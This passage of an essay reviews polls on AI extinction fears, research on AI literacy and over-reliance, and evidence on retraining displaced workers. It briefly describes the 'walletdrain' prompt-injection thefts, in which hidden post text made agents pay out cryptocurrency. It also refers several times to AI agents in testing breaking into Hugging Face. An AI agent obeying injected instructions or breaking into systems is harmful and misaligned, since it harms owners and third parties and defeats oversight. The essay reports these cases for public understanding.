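The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of American voters that used the same wording, 70 per cent agreed, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 only about 40 per cent did. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, a tenth of this audience's starting estimate, but unlike the audience, they were not told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone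 dies" in its title, so its views can't be generalised to other groups.

### Using AI, understanding it and fearing it

Most people learn about AI by using it, and they learn different things that way. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel report a series of studies in which people who scored worse on tests of AI literacy were typically more willing to use AI. This was true even though they tended to consider it less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did, and to fear its effects on humanity more. They were drawn to AI because it seemed like magic, whereas someone who knows roughly how a language model composes a poem is less amazed by the result.

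In these studies, people who knew less about AI tended to be both more afraid of it and more willing to use it. This suggests that fear won't necessarily make the public careful. National polling shows the same contradiction. In March 2026, 80 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Yet 51 per cent used it for research, while only 21 per cent trusted its answers most or almost all of the time.

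People who use AI a lot seem to worry about it less, though they are a different group from people who know a lot about it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) discusses this finding, which comes from Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. The presenter, David Brancaccio, couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity makes people trust AI or whether people who like technology use more of it. If familiarity does increase trust, it may also lead to over-reliance.

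AI experts worry even less about most things. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared about 1,000 AI experts with more than 5,000 American adults. It found that 56 per cent of the experts, but only 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. Part of this gap could reflect a difference in prospects, and not only the lack of public knowledge that the deficit model would blame. AI experts tend to have well-paid jobs in the field and can reasonably expect to gain more from it than a call-centre worker. More than half of each group, however, feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

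The gap between insiders and outsiders may be smaller on extinction. In another March 2026 survey, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Among those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43 per cent were concerned, compared with 41 per cent of all respondents. Working in technology is a rough proxy for understanding AI, since the industry also employs people in non-technical jobs. But if inside knowledge made a large difference, one might expect a gap of more than two points.

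### What the polls of 2026 asked

By the autumn the public was plainly worried. How worried depends a good deal on the question.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American polls on attitudes to AI, all of which found more people negative than positive. In Pew's, from June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Roser used only polls that chose people at random. He left out polls based on panels that anyone can join, because in one such poll 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did.

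The best recent evidence on public views about extinction from AI is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The table compares it with two other polls.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
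| Politico, September 2026 | How big the chance is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Nearly two thirds at least "moderate", including 17% "almost certain" |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Quinnipiac's question is quoted as Roser gives it, and the other two are paraphrased. The Politico figures come from *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), which gives the total as about two thirds, and from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The poll by The Argument, an American magazine, appears in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

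Differences in wording and timing could help explain the gap between 27 per cent and 73 per cent. The phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even small risks, so somebody who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can still be very concerned. To call the threat "likely", they would have to think the chance was much higher. Some people may also have changed their minds over the summer between the polls, after the break-in at Hugging Face and then the resignation.

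A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that asking people how "concerned" they are is ambiguous. YouGov asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". One person may answer based on how probable that is, and another based on how terrible it would be. Almost everyone would find it terrible, so a high number may reflect only that people don't want to die.

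Poll wording also affects what people seem to want done. According to Landymore, 48 per cent in the Politico poll agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, including slowing down, which 47 per cent chose. Only 30 per cent wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News poll from the same month, which also found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it.

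Some of the public's worry fits neither framing. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most people who fear a catastrophe thus seem to have human misuse of AI in mind. Outside the United States, the best-documented worry is economic. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about work in Pew's survey of 37 countries.

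### Fear without priority

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't name it as a top issue. In the Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, more than a quarter thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

About 2 per cent of voters therefore both thought extinction likely and named AI, which is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. Among voters who did not expect it, between 5 and 6 per cent named AI. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter considered AI important. The overall figure of 6 per cent may well have risen since September, but we still need to explain why it was so low.

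Many people who tick "likely" may not believe it in the way they believe their rent is due. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. Measuring what people fear is also different from measuring what they prioritize. In Chapman's survey, which ran in the spring, AI "harming the political process" was the third most common fear among Americans, behind corrupt officials and another world war. But a person can fear any number of things at once, whereas Jain's voters had two choices. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings were a poor guide to competition for attention for the same reason.

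In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that might close the gap. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They used maximum difference scaling, showing each participant four messages at a time and asking which was most compelling and which was least. Each participant did this 15 times and saw each message about three times. Participants had to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them rate every message highly.

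Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six and some other groups ranked it second to last. Still, no group of the general public liked it much.

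Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise people. They are worried about extinction themselves, and they hope that anger over jobs and children will lead to rules, such as compulsory safety testing, that also guard against catastrophe. Their result is awkward for anyone who wants to campaign on extinction directly, and they would presumably have been glad to find that they could do so. But it also suits the strategy that their paper recommends.

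The test measured which messages people picked on a screen, and nobody had to sign a petition or call a politician. There is reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead them to do either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. The understanding-and-skills framing encourages this response, which may be good advice for an individual worker but gives a legislator nothing to respond to. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject, and one odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

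### Why extinction leaves people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, so that a forecast of runaway progress sounds silly, and engage poorly with anything they can't relate to their own experience. The researchers borrowed all three explanations from work on other subjects and concede that nobody has tested them directly on AI.

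An example in the paper itself weakens the explanation that people avoid thinking about death. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reminded a vast audience of death for two hours and is famous for having moved public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was different because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities. That is a sensible reply, but it explains the difference entirely by people's experience. If people will face the thought of mass death once they have something real to picture, then avoiding that thought can't be the main obstacle.

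*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports similar results from focus groups held that summer. The firm Engagious played scripts about AI to liberals and conservatives, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. In July the script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the full story of Hugging Face had come out, and the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what the agents had done. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified and no longer thought catastrophe was far-fetched.

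These were a handful of focus groups run by a message-testing company. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including adding a passage admitting that it all sounded like Hollywood, so the result can't be attributed to the incident alone. But the result makes sense, because listeners only have to believe that an incident happened, while to accept an executive's warning they have to trust the executive. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Critics of the deficit model tend to forget about information like the incident, which people did not know and which changed what they thought when they heard it.

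The July script also used an argument from the understanding-and-skills framing, that AI is making people dumber, but it did poorly. People who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, although they worried about what it was doing to children. Engagious replaced the line with one about AI being dehumanising, which scored much better. So people have trouble seeing over-reliance, as well as extinction, as a danger to themselves, and those most affected by over-reliance are the least likely to notice it.

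Even someone who believes the danger is real may have no obvious way to act on it, which was also the problem with Coxon's posts. By contrast, a person who fears for her job can take a course, and a worried parent can take away a child's phone.

Support for regulation doesn't seem to require fear of catastrophe. In Engagious's first round, participants backed all six policies put to them, such as compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Nationally, 86 per cent of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, more than twice the share who are "very concerned" about human survival. But people who support safety standards in a poll and then vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol, put very little pressure on anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when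 the public does not rank an issue highly, officials and organised interests mostly decide the outcome among themselves.

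## Does teaching people about AI reduce harm?

Teaching people about AI could be worthwhile even if it had no effect on how they vote. A nurse who checks the dose a chatbot suggests protects her patient, whatever she thinks about the risk of human extinction. But a course protects people only if it changes what they do, which is harder to measure than how many people took it.

### What the courses contain

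Much of today's teaching goes back to a 2020 paper by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, the source of the established three-part definition of AI literacy. Two years before ChatGPT was released, they divided AI literacy into 17 competencies. One of these, according to Li and colleagues, is identifying AI's strengths and weaknesses. Others concern the part people play in building AI systems and how data shape the results.

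Two voluntary frameworks from 2026 show what governments now want people to learn about AI. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), which the European Commission and the OECD presented in June, is for schools. It has 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Feedback from more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries informed it, according to the official launch post (Rowe, 2026). *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026), issued in February, is mainly for workers and the people who train them.

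| | OECD and European Union | U.S. Department of Labor |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Pupils in primary and secondary school | Workers, jobseekers and students |
| Contents | 19 competences, each at three levels | Five content areas and seven principles for teaching them |
| Kinds of AI | Systems that predict or recommend, and systems that generate text or images | Mainly systems that generate text or images |
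| Wrong answers | Check other sources, then justify accepting, revising or rejecting the answer | Check facts against trusted sources and look for gaps and faulty logic |
| Wider effects | Bias, energy use, and whose interests a system serves | Confidential data, workplace rules, and misuse such as impersonation |

The school framework has more on the failures that Li and colleagues found people tend to miss, such as those that start with how developers collect data. The American framework has more on getting useful work out of a system, for example by giving it background information and revising requests. The two overlap most on checking answers. In one suggested lesson, pupils plan a visitor's day in their home town and compare an AI system's restaurant recommendations with other sources to see whether any are outdated or invented.

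Some of the facts in these courses may become outdated. According to the German edition of the school framework, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), AI simulates critical thinking and originality but has neither. That claim is debatable, but a pupil who concludes that AI can't produce anything new will be wrong. The Department of Labor recommends building courses from units that teachers can replace as the technology changes. This is sensible, but somebody has to keep rewriting the units.

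Some of this teaching already reaches many people. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026) describes Experience AI, a free programme that Google helped to fund and that has reached an estimated 2 million learners, most of them aged 11 to 14. It also describes AI Quests, a game that more than 200,000 people completed in its first six months. In one quest, players collect data on rainfall and river flow, judge the quality of the data, and train a model to predict floods. This is a good way to learn that bad data make bad models, but it may be less useful to a teenager deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer about her medication.

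### Skill and confidence

The easiest way to measure what a course has achieved is to ask people to rate themselves, rather than give them a knowledge test with right and wrong answers. *MAILS* (2023) presents a self-rating questionnaire, tested on 300 German-speaking adults. Its designers wrote 60 items on AI literacy and another 12 on abilities such as problem-solving and managing emotions around AI.

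Self-ratings can be a poor guide to whether a course made students safer users of AI. Suppose one student starts out confident, learns how often chatbots make up references, and rates her own skills lower at the end. Another learns a few technical terms and rates his higher. Judged by self-ratings, the course helped only him, though she may now be the safer user.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, report a mismatch between self-ratings and objective measures, and the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) also found only limited agreement between the two. Self-ratings are therefore a bad way to decide who is competent to use AI in a hospital, but they are still the right tool for measuring confidence, such as when a school wants to know which teachers feel unready.

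Many questionnaires and tests are also narrow. Li and colleagues cite a review which found that those measuring how well people use AI rarely cover its effects on society, and vice versa. Even a broad knowledge test doesn't measure behaviour, since somebody who can explain why chatbots make things up may still paste an unchecked reference into a report.

### What the experiments found

The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), in which researchers observed students who took part in an AI literacy workshop and did a science task with the help of a language model. The workshop improved how students managed their use of the model but barely changed their self-ratings, which also failed to predict how well they managed the model or did on the task. Questionnaires alone might therefore have suggested that the workshop had almost no effect.

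*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), by contrast, reports a gain in how much people thought they knew about AI. In the study, 141 people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training, while a control group of 133 received a different lesson. The role-players then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for the control group. This is a respectable effect of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, which would place the average role-player above roughly 72 per cent of the control group.

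Trust in AI fell in both groups, by 0.43 points among the role-players and 0.37 in the control group. The researchers suggest this is because both lessons covered AI's limitations. If so, teaching people to trust AI less may be fairly easy, but whether that helps them depends on which answers they stop trusting.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a user who can't tell which are wrong accepts 80 per cent of them. The user accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A course then makes the user warier of all the answers, so that they accept only 70 per cent, or 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. The user has avoided one error but rejected nine more right answers, which they now have to find some other way. That is worthwhile if the error was a fatal dose of medicine, but not if it was a museum's opening hours. The trade-off also gets worse as the system improves,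 because there are fewer errors to avoid.

Knowing the subject helps users recognise when an AI's answer is wrong, but it doesn't reliably protect them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with participants from an online panel on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion as a label without reasoning, the panel got 75.5 per cent of the questions wrong and the tutors 66 per cent. When the AI gave its reasoning without highlighting anything, the tutors had no statistically significant advantage. People who saw no AI suggestions made fewer mistakes on these questions than people who did.

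In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with help from a language model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only about 65 per cent of the time.

Physicians resisted 92 per cent of the wrong advice that came without a citation, but only 35 per cent of the wrong advice that came with one. Citations also made them more willing to accept correct advice when they had been mistaken (77 per cent, up from 34). The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest a risk in teaching people only to look for sources. Checking whether a source supports the answer protects readers, but those who are merely reassured by its presence may be worse off than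 if there had been none.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that courses include plain reports of what a given model tends to get right and wrong. Developers publish scores on standard tests, but few people know what 85 per cent on such a test means for their own questions. Courses could also correct particular misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation of its answer is reliable. This seems more promising than general lessons on how AI works, because it bears directly on which answers to check. However, someone would have to test each new model and write a new report.

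### People who misjudge themselves

People who overestimate how well they have done have little reason to check their work. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a paper by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) draws on, reports two studies with 246 and 452 participants. People scored better with AI but overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

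This finding is awkward for supporters of AI literacy, but it is a correlation and doesn't show that a course would make anyone a worse judge. People who know a lot about AI may use it more and grow confident because it usually works. The way literacy is measured could also explain the result. If people rate their own literacy, those who overrate it will probably overrate their performance on the task too.

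Overconfidence is not inevitable either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. On average, people who had worked with an AI assistant underestimated their scores by about half a question, and people who had worked without one by almost a whole question, though the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. People were also usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer would have the higher confidence about 75 per cent of the time for people who had worked without AI and 70 per cent for people who had worked with it, compared with 50 per cent for guesswork. The difference between the two groups could again have been due to chance.

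The researchers gave some participants feedback designed to make them think about their own thinking. Those participants handed less of the work to the assistant, but did not become significantly better at predicting their scores. The science workshop also changed what people did but not how they saw themselves. Because this feedback came during the work, a company could build it into its product for every user, including those who would never sign up for a course.

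### When AI acts for people

All these experiments are about answers that someone reads before acting. An AI agent can send the email, book the flight or pay the bill itself. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, argues that this undermines three assumptions behind AI literacy:

1. People can evaluate what the system produces. An agent may take dozens of steps that its user never sees.
2. People can reconsider before any harm is done. An agent can transfer money or delete records in a fraction of a second.
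3. People remain in control, and the system only informs them. With an agent, the system acts, and the user is a principal, someone who has given another party authority to act for her.

His best example is a kind of theft called "walletdrain", in which criminals hid instructions in public social media posts. When people's agents read the posts, the agents made cryptocurrency payments that their owners had never authorised. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because an agent may treat text it was only supposed to read as an instruction. The owners had not believed a false answer or failed to check a source, and they never saw the hidden instructions.

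Nama uses "debt" to mean a shortage of public knowledge that grows as companies release agents faster than anyone teaches people to supervise them. The companies create this debt, but their users bear the consequences. Nama thinks it compounds because people get used to granting permissions without looking at them, agents start to interact with other agents, and organisations that skip training once are less able to provide it later. National curricula typically take five to seven years to update, while agents change within months.

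The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured whether the shortage is compounding. Nama himself calls his evidence illustrative, and much of it comes from other kinds of AI or from fraud in general. His complaint that the major frameworks leave out delegation is also slightly out of date. The OECD and European Union's framework has a whole domain on dividing work between people and AI, and it expects the most advanced pupils to set checkpoints and monitor progress. But in the suggested lesson, pupils do this for an awareness campaign, pausing to compare AI-made slogans and pictures with what the audience needs, so they can see everything they are supposed to check. None of the 19 competences covers how much access to give an agent, or the danger that something the agent reads will turn it against its owner.

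Nama wants people to learn what authority they are granting an agent, how to monitor and limit it, who is responsible when it does harm, and how outsiders can manipulate it. This knowledge is most useful before the agent starts work. In the walletdrain thefts, monitoring would probably have come too late, because the payment had already gone through, but an owner who knew about prompt injection could have kept her savings out of the agent's reach.

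But people can only use this knowledge if the product lets them. According to Nama, users typically authorise an agent with a single "Allow" button, and can't give it access to their calendar without also giving it access to their bank account. The agent's log is written for programmers, and by default the agent carries out irreversible actions first and reports them afterwards. Nama calls such defaults "literacy interventions" because they determine whether users learn to supervise an agent. One could equally conclude that better defaults would protect people who had learned nothing, since a daily spending limit, for example, works whether or not the customer knows what prompt injection is.

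### Four harms

The case for user knowledge is clearest for over-reliance, because a user who doubts an answer can look it up. She needs to know which answers to doubt, and a course can help with that. She also needs an independent way to check them. This often depends on subject knowledge, so ordinary lessons in chemistry or history may protect people from over-relying on chatbots as much as lessons about AI do. Checking also takes time, which depends on employers. A nurse with four minutes for each patient will check very little, however good her training.

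Fraud is different because the criminal wants to fool the victim and will adapt to whatever the victim has learned. Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her son and says he has been in an accident and needs money. If she knows that software can clone a voice from a recording, she has a reason to hang up and ring her son's usual number. This habit will protect her even when the clone is perfect. Learning to hear the flaws in a cloned voice is less useful, because developers keep removing them, and someone who trusts her ear may not call back to check. The same goes for learning to spot AI-made pictures or text by their mistakes.

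Even if training makes people better at resisting fraud, the number of victims may still rise because AI lets criminals make many more attempts. For example, if criminals make 100,000 calls and 2 per cent succeed, there are 2,000 victims. If training then halves the success rate to 1 per cent but AI lets the criminals make a million calls, there are 10,000 victims. Without the training there would have been 20,000, but anyone looking only at the total would think it had failed. Training also does nothing about frauds that bypass the victim, such as when a thief uses her stolen details to deceive a bank or plants instructions for her AI agent to find.

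With other kinds of misuse, the people harmed often have no decision to make. If an attacker uses AI to shut down a hospital's computers or to help make a pathogen, knowing about AI won't protect a patient. The knowledge that could help belongs to a few people in the right jobs, such as the hospital's security staff or a DNA supplier who notices a suspicious order. The Department of Labor wants workers to learn how people can misuse AI and how to report it. That may stop an employee from impersonating a colleague as a joke, but it won't stop someone who means harm. Propaganda is a partial exception, because it works only if enough people believe it. A more sceptical public is harder to sway, provided that people don't also start to doubt true reports.

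Loss of control begins in training and testing, which users have no part in, but users can influence how much authority a system has when something goes wrong. An agent that can read a calendar is less dangerous than one that runs a payroll. The path to AI takeover that Ajeya Cotra describes depends on companies and governments granting that authority, so the judgement of managers and officials matters more than the public's. A course on delegation might make managers and officials more careful, but fear that a less careful rival will get ahead could weaken its effect.

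Ordinary users are even less likely to notice such a system misbehaving. OpenAI failed to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face despite the early signs, and a customer with an "Allow" button and a log she can't read has much less information. If she notices something odd, she can withdraw her own agent's access and perhaps report it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so they had no customers who could have noticed.

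## Can new skills protect workers?

Someone who has lost her job to a chatbot gets little help from knowing when to doubt one. She may need a new occupation, and the usual advice is to retrain. One of the best-known people to give this advice is Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the Google Brain research team and co-founded Coursera, which offers online courses.

### Overpopulation on Mars

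In March 2016 Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He told a conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). He accepted that robots might one day be clever enough to worry about, and he didn't mind other people setting up committees to study the danger. But he expected AI to replace jobs "in the next couple of years".

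In *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones* (Lashinsky, 2017), Ng offered a rule of thumb that AI can probably take over any mental task a person does in less than a second. At Stanford, he complained that hype about evil AI hid the more serious problem of lost jobs (Lynch, 2017). Americans had overhauled their schools and universities when machines took over farm work, and Ng wanted a similar effort for people who lose their jobs to software, with the government paying the unemployed to study. That July, according to VentureBeat, he told an audience that many people whose jobs were about to disappear didn't know it because they didn't understand AI.

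This is partly a forecast about AI and partly a claim about what deserves attention. Forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Ng thought it inconceivable that computers could learn to think, and they now produce original mathematics. He also predicted that AI would soon replace jobs, but ten years later the American unemployment rate was 4.3 per cent, a figure he now cites.

The claim about priorities depends on the forecast, because the Mars comparison works only if dangerous AI is about as remote as a crowded Mars. That is much harder to believe since AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but Ng has not changed his view. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). In 2023 he had put the chance of extinction at roughly one in 10 million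 over a century. At those odds, the expected toll is 800 deaths in a hundred years, so lost jobs plainly come first. Evan Hubinger's estimate is a million times higher and covers only a decade.

Worrying about jobs because AI is powerful is also in tension with dismissing extinction risk because AI is weak. Ng's priorities make most sense if AI becomes good enough to take millions of jobs but not good enough to escape control. This is possible, but it becomes harder to assume with each new kind of work that AI learns to do well.

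In 2017 Ng thought the hype about AI was hiding job losses, but he has since changed his mind. "There will be no AI jobpocalypse", he wrote in May 2026 in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* (Ng, 2026). He argued that AI companies exaggerate how many employees their products can replace, and that other businesses blame AI for layoffs that really resulted from hiring too many people during the pandemic. In October he was still urging students and workers to learn new skills, and wanted education to prepare people for "the jobs of 2028 and beyond", according to IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026).

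### What the argument needs

The case for training doesn't depend on Ng's record as a forecaster. It needs the following to be true:

1. Enough jobs remain that people with the right skills can do, and that employers would rather give to a person than to an AI system.
2. Training gives people those skills, and employers recognise them.
3. The workers who need the training can get it, and can then take the jobs.

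Even excellent training won't help workers if there are no jobs, or if they can't afford to go six months without pay while they train.

### Which jobs remain

The American labour market has become harder for some young people to enter, though it has not collapsed. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford have followed payroll records since the release of ChatGPT, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) gives their latest results. They compare occupations by exposure, meaning how many of the tasks AI could do. In June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

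Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against two other popular explanations. But the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before most people used generative AI.

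Using survey data, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Unemployment can stay steady while fewer graduates work in exposed occupations, because a graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst may take a job in a shop.

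In both the United States and France, employers seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring fewer young people. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts have also been ending, and firms that use AI intensively do not employ significantly fewer people overall than other firms.

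Most training programmes for displaced workers are designed for people who have lost a job, but employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) gives official figures of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in the United States in 2023 and 2,753,000 in the spring of 2026, a fall of about 4 per cent. Between 30 and 45 per cent of contact centre staff leave every year, so an employer can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. The people who lose out are applicants who were never hired, and retraining offices have difficulty finding them.

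### Why software and call centres differ

Ng is optimistic about jobs because he thinks AI might do 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in many of them, making the remaining human work more valuable, according to Huxiu's *吴恩达：AI改变的是任务而非岗位，技能错位才是年轻人就业难题* (2026), a Chinese summary of a recent interview. His favourite example is software engineering, where American job postings have gone up even though AI is very good at the work.

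But more valuable work doesn't always mean more jobs. Suppose a project takes ten hours and AI does four of them. The firm now needs only six hours of human work per project, so to keep all its staff on the same hours, it must sell two-thirds more projects. The table shows how this increase grows as AI does a larger share of the work.

| Share of the work that AI does | Extra sales needed to keep every job |
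|---|---|
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 90% | 900% |

Demand for software might keep growing for a while as it becomes cheaper to produce, because people want many programs they can't currently afford. But hardly anyone will call their bank twice as often to query a bill because answering the phone has become cheaper.

After more than a decade of growth, global call centre employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts it 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow at about the same rate as other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

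Other reports are more positive. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), though entry-level opportunities are a concern there too. That industry includes information technology as well as phone calls, so it could grow while call centres shrink worldwide. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Revelio's figures, because it describes overseas call centre employment as "still skyrocketing". American companies may be moving calls abroad faster than AI is taking them over, in which case total employment could fall while some countries gain jobs.

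### What training achieves

The best evidence that training can work comes from sectoral programmes, which prepare people for jobs in one well-paid industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials that assigned places in these programmes at random. Trainees went on to earn 12 to 34 per cent more than applicants who missed out. For someone who would otherwise earn $25,000 a year, that is an extra $3,000 to $8,500.

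The gains came mainly from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, rather than just getting more of them into work. The effective programmes offer support such as an industry-recognised certificate, help with job applications and financial support, according to J-PAL (2022), a network of researchers who run randomised trials. Some of the gains last. Year Up, a programme for low-income young adults, was still raising earnings substantially after seven years, according to Social Programs That Work, a website that rates such evidence.

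These programmes also screen applicants for basic skills and motivation before the draw, so the trials can't show what training would do for people who fail the screening. The trials also enrolled people on low wages. A bookkeeper who loses a $60,000 salary at 50 gains little from a course that prepares her for a $30,000 job. Results also vary by provider. Of four organisations that ran the same American programme, the most experienced had large and consistent effects, and one had no positive effect.

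Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied people closer to the ones that AI threatens. They used records of training funded by the American government under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act between 2012 and 2024. The most common exposed occupations among the trainees included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to an interview about the study in Harvard Gazette (2025). Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar people who asked for help but received only job-search assistance. Training raised the earnings of workers from exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020, and by $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024.

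The difference is large, but some of it may reflect the determination of those who enrolled, because nobody assigned these people at random. Most of the gain came from people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, though learning to work with AI also helped. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), reported a penalty for trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations. The later version finds that many occupations are "AI-retrainable", meaning that workers can benefit from training for more exposed work. Still, trainees did best on average by moving to less exposed work, which differs from the usual advice to become good at using AI.

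*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examines the same government programme but concludes that it has largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because very few people in that paper's sample received formal retraining. Training can therefore help those who get it a great deal, even if the programme as a whole does little for the people it is meant to serve.

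Apprenticeships had the best record in that paper, and the Stanford payroll data may help explain why. Jobs for young people have declined in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Jobs for experienced workers have increased in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. If AI is best at what people can write down, a classroom course may teach the skills that are losing value. Apprentices learn tacit knowledge, but they need an employer to take them on, and employers are hiring fewer beginners.

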